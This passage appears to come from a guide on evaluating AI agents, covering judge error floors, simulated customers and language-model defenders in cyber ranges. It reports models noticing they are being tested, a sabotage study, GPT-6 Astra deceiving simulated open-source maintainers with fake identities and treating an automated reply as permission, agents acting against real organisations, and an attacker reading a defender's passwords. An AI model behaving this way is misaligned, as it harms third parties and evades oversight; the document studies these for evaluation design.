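The judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false positives, the floor with two judges is 22% instead of 2%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of the test responses, but on only 17% of those that the other three got wrong. The researchers also found requests on which the judges nearly always agreed with each other but often disagreed with people. A program that looks for copied phone numbers may be a better second grader than another language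 model, although requiring both graders to flag a leak would exclude cases where the agent only hints at the number.

A stricter threshold also reduces false positives but misses more leaks. In the table, it lowers the floor to 10% but misses 30% of individual leaks. It works better when the judge scores real leaks higher than false alarms. For one judge in the same study, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. At an AUROC of 0.5, a stricter threshold would usually discard about the same share of real successes as of false ones. The company should choose its threshold using a separate set of labelled calls.

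### Measuring the floor with known failures

The company can measure the floor by running the whole test on an agent that can't leak. For example, it could remove the agent's access to every account except Dana's, then make ten calls per task with the same judge and scoring rule. Any task scored as a leak is a false alarm. This method doesn't assume that errors are independent, so the measured floor includes mistakes that the judge repeats on particular tasks.

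Suppose the known-failure run reports leaks on 40 of 100 tasks and the real test reports them on 50. If false alarms are equally common on tasks with and without real leaks, the company can remove the floor with

corrected pass@k = (reported pass@k − floor) / (1 − floor)

This gives (50 − 40) / 60, or about 17%, close to the true 18% in the example. But with 100 tasks in each run, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% interval extends from about zero to nearly 40%. A high floor mainly indicates that the company needs a better judge or human review.

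The known failures also have to resemble the agent's ordinary failures. An agent that never sees the former husband's record may give simple refusals that are easy to judge, while the real agent may open the record, discuss it vaguely and keep the number private. The measured floor will then be too low. The specialists should also check some of the runs to confirm that they contain no leak.

A known-failure run doesn't change how many leaks the judge misses and can't be used to measure that number. To measure it, the company needs runs with known leaks, including partial and indirect ones. It could create these runs by adding leaks to copies of clean trajectories, but artificial leaks may be easier to spot than real ones.

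### When every call has to go well

For pass^k, where the event is a correctly handled request, the runs to review are those the judge rejects. For the earlier agent that handles 90% of requests correctly, the same judge will reject about 185 of 1,000 runs, including 90 in which the agent handled the request correctly. If the specialists restore these 90, the reported pass^8 rises from 19% to 45%, close to the real 43%. The remaining error comes from bad runs that the judge passed, which the specialists would find only by also reading some of the accepted runs.

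## Simulated users, targets and tools

The broadband company has to build and test the model that plays the customer, Dana Reed, as carefully as it tests the judge, because no judge can fix a call that the simulated customer has spoiled.

### Building a simulated counterpart

The company starts with a role prompt that describes who the model is playing and how that person talks. Dana, for example, might be a busy customer who writes short messages and answers only the agent's questions.

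The prompt also gives the model a private goal, which the agent must discover through conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a *τ-bench* task in which a customer has ordered goods worth more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on the card. The customer first wants to split the payment. If the agent can't do that, the customer asks about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and only then about cancelling the order. The task becomes much easier if the simulated customer offers to cancel in the first message.

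The company must also decide what the simulated caller knows. Dana knows her own account details and her former husband's name, but the company should leave his phone number out of the prompt. If the prompt included it, the simulated caller could mention it, the agent could repeat it, and the search for copied numbers would record a leak. For facts missing from the prompt, the company can use the rule Seshadri and colleagues gave human participants, who could say they were unsure but could not make anything up.

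Some tests do need a counterpart that knows the answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) cites a test of literature-search agents in which the simulated user sees the papers the agent has to find. The researchers who ran the test had to check that the simulated user did not reveal those papers.

A stopping rule determines when the conversation ends. Dana could hang up when she gets the number, after the third refusal or after 20 messages. The test software should record which condition ended each call, because a sudden rise in calls that reach the message limit often means the two models are repeating themselves.

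The agent should see only what it would see in real use, which here means Dana's messages and the results of its own tool calls. The role prompt, the stop signal and labels such as "simulated_user" in message headers or file names must stay hidden from it.

A model that makes up tool results also needs a list of facts about the imaginary system and a record of every result so far. If the agent changes an address and then looks up the account, the new address has to appear. A real test database keeps track of such changes automatically, so the broadband company uses one for its account tools. Simulated tools make more sense when the real system, such as the whole internet or an AI company's research systems, would be dangerous or very expensive to build.

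### Signs that the simulation has failed

People who read the transcripts can look for five common faults.

| Fault | Sign in the transcript | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers information | Dana's first message contains everything the agent needs | The agent gets credit without having to ask |
| Gives in too easily | Dana accepts the first refusal, or agrees to a change she didn't want | The agent looks safer or more capable than it is |
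| Leaves its role | Dana offers to help the agent or mentions her instructions | The rest of the conversation tests nothing useful |
| Contradicts earlier tool results | A credit disappears from an account that nobody has changed | The agent gets blamed for a fault in the simulation |
| Shows that the setting is a test | Addresses end in "example.com", or a tool offers exactly the access a wrongdoer would want | The agent may behave differently than in real use |

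*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from *τ-bench* of simulated users behaving differently from people. A person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

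Real customers can be talkative or agreeable, so one simulated caller like this doesn't prove that the simulation is bad, but it is a problem if simulated callers behave this way too often. Zhou and colleagues found politeness markers such as "please" in 49% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of people's. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in only 1%.

### 31 simulators and 451 people

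In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent on the same 165 tasks throughout and changed only the customer. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, with three people on each task, and compared them with 31 models in the same role.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a simulator that lowers the score is not necessarily more realistic.

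They also combined six measures of similarity to people, covering conversation style, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, ahead of the more capable GPT-5 at 72.4, so a more capable model may be no better at playing a customer.

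The 63.6% probably doesn't reflect the full range of real customers. A model judge screened the human conversations and removed those where the participant followed the instructions poorly, but real customers are often careless or confused. The participants were also playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake.

The success measure also has problems. It compares the final database with one expected result, but participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. They may have been wrong in some cases, because customers can't always tell whether a change went through. The 14-point gap is in database results, and the gap in customer satisfaction could differ. The simulator's ratings would not settle this, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale.

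### Hard tasks, easy tasks and dialects

*Lost in Simulation* looked at where the gap occurs. Seshadri and colleagues ran each of *τ-bench*'s 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent completed them, from never to always, and chose three from each of the six groups. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with the same agent.

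The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with the simulated customer on the same tasks. Some differences were much larger when the tasks were grouped by how many of five runs the agent had completed with the simulator. On tasks it had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, compared with 60% with the simulator. The average gap across the six groups, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

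Chance explains some of this pattern. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the "0%" group were probably easier than they looked. Likewise, some in the "100%" group were probably harder. Running the simulator again on the 18 chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap came from the selection. The measure also ignores direction, so random differences add to the average gap instead of cancelling out.

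The comparison between groups of people is more reliable, because each group's results are set against the same simulated ones.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
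| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The groups also differed by race, so the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Conversations with human customers also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone in 62% of the human ones and 40% of the simulated ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend more time on the agent's errors and less on helping it deal with customers who misunderstand or leave out information.

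Both teams tried to make the simulator more realistic by changing its prompt, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its score on the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the gap for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

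### When the target is too gullible

An agreeable simulator mainly makes an agent look more helpful in customer service, but it can make the agent look dangerous in a test of manipulation. OpenAI used an early test of this kind, MakeMePay, in 2024 and 2025. The tested model played a con artist and tried to persuade another model to hand over some of an imaginary $100. OpenAI reported how often the target paid and how much it gave.

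Both figures depend on the target. A model trained to be helpful may pay anyone who asks politely, especially since the money isn't real, while one trained to recognise scams may never pay. These invented results show how the same two agents could look against three different targets.

| Target | Paid after a plain request | Paid agent A | Paid agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 85% | 96% | 97% |
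| Moderately cautious | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Very suspicious | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The test distinguishes between agents only when the target is cautious. The gullible target is so easy to persuade that even a script that says "please send me some money" scores 85%. Evaluators should include a plain request like this in every persuasion test, because without it a high score could reflect how readily the target gives money rather than how persuasive the agent is.

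Even the middle row doesn't predict how many people would pay. People have real money to lose and may know the usual tricks, but they may also be frightened, lonely or in a hurry. MakeMePay could therefore compare how well models persuaded one particular target, but not measure how much money they would take from the public.

### A simulated AI company

In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tool results. It was also one of the four models that Souly and colleagues tested, so in some runs the same model was on both sides of the conversation.

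The software came from Petri, an open-source tool for automated safety tests. Souly and colleagues found that Petri's basic version often produced unrealistic scenarios, with suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results and simulated users who didn't act like real ones. So they copied the tools and working methods of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by inspecting the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers.

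To check whether this helped, they took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the tested models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

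The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, and the models could usually tell them from real work, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Better tool results can't fix this, since an opportunity to sabotage safety research is suspicious in itself. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the Opus preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates probably understate how often the models suspected a test, since a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

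Petri lets the simulator return to an earlier point and try again, so one scenario can produce several branches. This often happens after the tested model refuses or mentions a test. Suppose the model mentions a test in only the first of three branches. The scenario's rate of test mentions is 0% if evaluators count the last branch, 100% if they count a mention in any branch, and 33% if they average the branches. Souly and colleagues report all three measures. The last branch tends to show less suspicion because the simulator has already abandoned the branches where it noticed suspicion. Counting a mention in any branch works like pass@k, so the chance that a grader's false alarm affects the result rises with each branch.

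The simulator's persistence also affected refusal rates. In runs without a human user, when a model stopped early, the simulator had to send at least five reminders before it could start a new branch. Some models that had refused at first began the task after two or three reminders, so a simulator that stopped after one would have produced a higher refusal rate from the same models.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Their realism checks make this result more informative than one from the basic version of Petri, but the checks can't rule out that a model sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody is watching.

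### Simulated open-source maintainers

AISI also used a simulation to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software projects unrelated to its task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Many open-source projects accept code from strangers, so their maintainers, who review each contribution, are an obvious target.

AISI's first results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that AISI gave the agent difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment that appeared to have internet access. Other models simulated all the tool calls, and the agent could not reach any real network.

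In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, the agent targeted simulated open-source projects outside its task. It wrote malicious contributions, invented identities to deceive developers and sometimes made useful contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions prohibited internet use, the agent targeted such projects in 2 of 500 runs.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of supply chain attacks by AI agents. The safeguards that normally block such attacks were switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agent submitted harmless code, praised it from other fake accounts, and eventually got a reviewer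 to approve the malicious version.

Punto Informatico says humans did the review. That is probably a misunderstanding, at least if the September test used the same design as the first one, in which models produced all the output of the agent's tools. A model would then also have written the maintainers' replies.

This matters for the 29.2% because an attack that needs approval succeeds only if the simulated reviewer is fooled. Real maintainers might be more suspicious of a new account or too busy to look closely. The agent's decision to write malicious code and invent identities does not depend on what the reviewer does next. Evaluators should therefore report attempted and completed attacks separately, and treat the attempt rate as the better evidence of the agent's willingness to break the rules.

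The agent's supervisor was also simulated. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, so the rate partly depends on this vague reply. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

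Neither Gooding nor Help Net Security reports how AISI graded the runs or how often its grader was wrong. The first test's results suggest that false positives were rare. Even if both positives in the 500 runs that prohibited internet use were false, the same error rate would explain only about 2 of the 60 positives in the other group. But this is only a rough check, because runs with more internet activity may be harder to grade.

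AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. Gooding reports that Astra often recognised that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. An agent that believes nobody can get hurt may do things it would otherwise avoid. However, other models have taken unauthorised actions after wrongly deciding that a real environment was simulated, so behaviour can still be harmful when an agent suspects a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate cyber evaluation with open internet access, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

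### Checks before trusting the result

The broadband company can test its simulated caller, Dana, against three scripted agents before any real agent talks to her. The first always refuses, and Dana should press exactly twice more before hanging up. The second asks for a fact that isn't in her instructions, and she should say she doesn't know. The third reads out the phone number at once, and she should end the call. Running each script 50 times takes little compute and will catch many faults in the prompt.

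The company should then replace the model that plays Dana, keeping the tasks, agent and judge the same. When Seshadri and colleagues did this on all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Comparing simulators from several developers is better than comparing two versions from one, but similar scores could still all be too high, because most of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were too easy on the agent.

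Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard ones. If the company picks these tasks by difficulty, it should run the simulator on them again before comparing its results with the human ones, to avoid the selection problem in *Lost in Simulation*. With 100 human conversations, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is usually small enough to reveal a gap of 14 points but not one of 5.

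Human participants are needed even when the company cares only about differences between conditions. Wang and Hu compared simulated users with published data on how often people rely on an AI's answer in different subject areas. In their more controlled test, the best of four older open models was off by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference.

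For the leak test, the human callers should know Dana's goal but choose their own words and tricks. They may find leaks that no simulator provokes, and the company can add the tricks that caused them to the role prompt. The company should then check the new version with different people, because the first group's calls shaped it.

When a simulator makes a serious mistake, the company can discard the call and run it again, as *EVA-Bench* does. It should define a serious mistake in advance, and whoever applies the definition shouldn't know whether the agent leaked. It should also report how many calls it discarded for each agent. If one agent's confusing replies often cause the simulator to break role, discarding those calls removes some of that agent's worst conversations from the results.

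The final report should give a separate result for each simulator. These invented leak rates for two agents show why.

| Who played Dana | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 4% | 9% |
| Simulator 2 | 11% | 12% |
| Simulator 3 | 15% | 8% |
| People (100 calls per agent) | 12% | 10% |

Averaged over the three simulators, both agents leak in about 10% of calls and seem equally safe. The separate rows show that agent A is safer with one caller and agent B with another. The company should read the calls behind simulators 1 and 3 to find out what each caller did differently. There are too few human calls to rank the agents, but they suggest simulator 1 is too easy on agent A.

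## Using a language model as the defender in attack evaluations

The broadband company also wants to know whether criminals could use an agent to break into its account database. Evaluators usually test such attacks on a cyber range, where the machines may be well configured and run security software, but nobody reads the alerts or changes anything during the attack. A language model can play the defender and costs much less than a team of people. The result then depends on that model and the network it defends, as well as on the attacker.

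### A hardened network with nobody on watch

Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11.

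The success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models. With so few runs, their true rates could be as low as about 74% and 72%, or both could be near 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra was still faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are good evidence that an agent can get through a well-configured network without human help, but much weaker evidence about a network that somebody is watching. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists the limitations AISI gave. The machines ran endpoint protection, which is software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on each machine, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The network was small, with no real users, and one of the usual Windows protections was off.

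A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The result therefore covers what an agent can do once it is partly inside the network. AISI plans to test agents starting both outside and inside the network in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

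In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. They are also not evidence that such a team would have stopped the models, since fifteen hours gives defenders time to react only if they notice the attack.

Attack ability and the ability to avoid detection may not improve together. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test range without a defender would show the improvement in attacks but could not measure evasion.

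### What happened when researchers added a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without a model defending them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied some of the networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes the technology as "a military-grade asset". The researchers report their defenders' failures in detail, but independent teams should repeat the experiments.

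The first set used two networks from an open-source range, with a 60-minute limit. The score was the number of flags the attacker captured. With each type of defence, the two defending models gave the same or almost the same result.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
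| Defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The second set used two more complex commercial ranges, one modelled on a company and the other on a military intelligence exercise. Here the score was the number of machines on which the attacker gained full control. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

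| Network | Defender | Machines compromised | Length of attack | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None (best run) | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min | no defender |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | about 2 hours |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | about 20 minutes |
| Military | None | 16, including some outside the planned 15 | about 48 h over several sessions | no defender |
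| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | never |

In their summary of these results, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% figure comes from the enterprise network, where the attacker compromised 6 machines against Opus 4.6, compared with 11 in the best undefended run. The summary omits some of their less successful defences. Attackers captured 60% to 70% of the flags when the defender protected only one machine, and they compromised 11 of the 13 enterprise machines when alias2-mini was the defender.

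Even the fall from 11 compromised machines to 6 could be chance, since each defender was tested in only one run. In another undefended run on the enterprise network, the attacker also compromised only 6 machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The attacker still gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts across the network, although this took much longer with Opus 4.6 defending.

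### How a smaller model matched a frontier one

As a defender, Alias2-mini did as well as Opus 4.6 on the open-source range, although it had captured no flags there as an attacker. Locking down machines is evidently much easier for a defender with full administrative access than breaking into them is for an attacker. When both models stop every attack, the test is also too easy to show which one defends better.

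On the military network, alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 because strong passwords and existing limits on login attempts kept the attacker out. It had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Opus 4.6 detected the attack and blocked it on the right machines within 48 minutes.

On the enterprise network, the defender's own decisions mattered more. Alias2-mini detected the attacker about six times faster than Opus 4.6 but didn't change the stolen or factory-set passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out. Opus 4.6 changed the domain's passwords but overlooked those on the monitoring system, and eventually lost the network because of this. The defender that detected the attack fastest lost the most machines, while one that never detected it lost none, so evaluators should report detection,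 containment and the final outcome separately.

The attackers were told to work quietly but produced thousands of failed logins and other alerts, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their tests probably overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that current real-world attack tools favour speed over stealth, which makes it reasonable to include noisy attackers in a test. However, a defender tested only against noisy attackers may fail against a quiet one.

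### When the network decides the result

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study by members of the same team. Opus 4.6 imitated five known hacking groups against the same two defending models on an enterprise network and a military network, for a total of 20 experiments. The attackers succeeded in all ten experiments on the enterprise network, while all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

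The winner varied with the network, but not with the choice of defender or hacking group. An evaluator who used only the enterprise network would have concluded that both defenders were useless, and one who used only the military network would have recommended either. This was not a fault in the study's design, since its main aim was to test how well an agent can imitate known groups. But it shows that ranking attackers or defenders on a single network can mislead.

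The results also don't show that the two defenders are equally good. If each defender faced the five groups once on the enterprise network, it lost all five times, which is consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. Win-loss counts also leave out how many machines the attackers compromised, which ranged from 2 to 12 across the enterprise experiments.

It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed on the military network. The follow-up had no undefended runs, and each experiment lasted about six hours. In the earlier study, an undefended attacker needed about 48 hours to succeed, so the follow-up's attackers might have failed in six hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating their scans. That may be true of those sessions,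 but the earlier attacker succeeded only after several sessions. A few six-hour runs without a defender would have shown whether the attackers could succeed in that time.

The follow-up also reports that defenders had previously reduced attacker success by 0% to 55%, whereas the first paper reported a reduction to between 0% and 55%. Someone who reads only the follow-up would think the most effective defence stopped about half of the attacks instead of all of them.

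### How the score can stay flat while attacks improve

Static ranges eventually become too easy for new models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see model defenders as a solution, because attackers and defenders would both improve as AI advances, so the range would stay difficult. This is an advantage in a contest, but it can be a serious problem when measuring how dangerous a model is, as these invented attack success rates for three generations of a model illustrate.

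| Attacker | No defender | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 60% | 30% | 12% | 5% |
| Generation 2 | 82% | 56% | 30% | 12% |
| Generation 3 | 93% | 79% | 56% | 30% |

If evaluators always pair attackers with defenders of the same generation, they will report a 30% success rate three times and may conclude that the risk hasn't changed. Against Defender 1, however, the rate rises from 30% to 79%. The broadband company would face that increase if criminals adopted the new model before the company updated its defences.

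A model's attack and defence abilities may not improve at the same rate. Opus 4.6 was a far better attacker than alias2-mini but no better as a defender on the open-source range. If a new model improves more at defence than at attack, attack success will fall in a test that uses it on both sides, even though its attacks have become more dangerous to targets it isn't defending.

To measure attack ability, evaluators have to keep the defender fixed, including its model version, instructions, tools, passwords and head start. A company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, so at least one defender should be a model that the evaluators can store and run themselves.

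As attackers improve, a fixed defender will eventually be too weak to reveal differences between the strong ones. Evaluators can then add a stronger defender, but they should run some of the old attackers against it and some of the new attackers against the old defender. Without this overlap, a drop in attack success after the change could be due to either a weaker attacker or a better defender.

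### A crossed design

A better test runs every attacker against every defence on several networks. For the broadband company, the defences could be as follows.

| Defence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No defender | Whether the attack would have failed anyway |
| Script with fixed rules | Whether the model's decisions add anything |
| Two fixed models from different developers | Whether the ranking of attackers depends on one model's weaknesses |
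| Human security team, on some networks only | Whether the model defenders resemble real ones |

Comparing results with a baseline run without a defender avoids crediting the defender for the attacker's own failures. On the 30-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded a defence success of 33% for a defender on a database machine, because the attacker failed to capture 10 of the 30 flags. The attacker also failed to capture 10 flags without any defender, so the figure to report is the change in the number captured, which was zero.

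A script is a strong baseline when the task is simple. Both models defended the open-source range mainly by restricting logins and blocking network connections, which an administrator could write a script to do. If the script stops as many attacks as the model, the company learns little about the model's judgement from the test. A script also behaves the same way in every run, so it is useful for comparing attackers over several years.

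Human defenders are expensive, so the company can use them in fewer runs. Suppose it tests three attackers on four networks with the first four defences (none, the script and two models), ten times each, for a total of 480 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the attackers alone would cost about $81,000. If people defended two of the networks three times against each attacker, they would need 18 sessions, or about 280 hours at Astra's median run length on Zero Energy. Each human team should defend a given network only once, because people remember earlier sessions.

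Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the attack success rate for a single combination. If five attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 76%. Averages over the four networks are more precise, but they apply only to those networks. To predict results on other networks, the company would learn more from adding networks than from repeating attacks on the ones it has.

Evaluators must also prevent the agents from interfering with each other outside the rules. In one run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included the administrators' passwords, on a computer the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Some attackers also targeted the range's management system. Evaluators should exclude such runs from the estimate of attack success, report them separately and fix the isolation before continuing.

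### Separating the agent from the security product

Networks usually have security products that block some attacks automatically. If a defending agent works alongside one, the evaluator can't credit the agent with every attack that fails. The simplest check is to run the attacks with the product on and off, both with and without the agent. Here are some invented results.

| Attacks stopped | Product off | Product on |
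|---|---|---|
| **No defending agent** | 5% | 40% |
| **Defending agent** | 35% | 55% |

With the product on, the agent raises the share of attacks stopped by 15 points, from 40% to 55%. Reporting that the agent "stopped 55% of attacks" would credit it with attacks that the product stopped. The agent adds twice as much when the product is off, because some of the attacks it can stop would otherwise have been stopped first by the product. Zero Energy corresponds to the top right cell, with endpoint protection and no agent.

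The logs should record whether the product, the agent or an existing setting took each action. This helps explain individual runs, but it can't replace the four-way comparison. If the product blocks an attack in the first minute, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent would have stopped it an hour later.

Evaluators can use recorded logs to test separately how well the agent finds intrusions. Every agent then sees the same evidence, which isn't possible in a live contest because each defender's actions change what the attacker does next. The recordings should include days without an attack, so that the evaluator can count false alarms as well as missed intrusions. A good result shows only that the agent can recognise an attack, which isn't always enough to stop it. Alias2-mini recognised an attack within 20 minutes but still lost the enterprise network.

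### Why the network needs ordinary traffic

A defender can stop every attack by disconnecting every machine. On the 30-machine network, the defences that kept the attacker from capturing any flags came close to this, since they also made every server unreachable. In another run, Opus 4.6 made a web server unreachable by mistake and locked itself out. The attacker captured two fewer flags as a result, which improved the defence score.

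For the broadband company, that would mean customers who can't pay their bills and staff who can't open an account. The range therefore needs simulated customers and employees who log in, change addresses and look up payments throughout the test. Simple scripts can do most of this, and evaluators who use language models instead need to check the models as they would any simulated user. The company can then report two results for each defence, as in this invented example.

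| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Disconnects everything | 0% | 0% |
| Defender A | 25% | 97% |
| Defender B | 15% | 70% |

Defender B performs better against attacks than Defender A, but it also prevents almost a third of legitimate work. The company should decide before the test how much disruption it can tolerate. If it requires at least 95% of ordinary tasks to succeed, Defender A is the only acceptable choice of the three.

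Ordinary traffic should include harmless actions that look suspicious, such as a large backup at night, an employee who mistypes a password six times, or an administrator who connects from a hotel. A defender that has seen only traffic without such actions may block anything unusual. The test also needs some runs without an attacker. A defending model that is told an attack will start in 30 minutes can reasonably treat the next odd event as hostile, whereas a real security team goes long periods without a serious intrusion.

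### Small chances of detection over a long attack

If an attack takes 32 steps and the defender has an independent 5% chance of detecting each one, the chance that it misses every step is 0.95^32, or about 19%. The defender therefore detects at least one step in about 81% of such attacks.

The result is sensitive to the number of steps. An attacker that needs only 16 steps goes undetected 44% of the time, even though the chance of detection at each step is still 5%. A new model can therefore be harder to catch because it makes fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at hiding. Doubling the detection rate to 10% per step leaves only 3% of 32-step attacks undetected.

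The assumption that a defender detects each step independently is doubtful, as it was for a judge's errors over several attempts. A defender may be unable to see certain kinds of activity. In the extreme case, it detects every step of one attack in 20 and no steps of the others. Its average detection rate per step is still 5%, but 95% of attacks go unnoticed. Evaluators should directly measure how many attacks the defender detects rather than calculate that number from the average per step.

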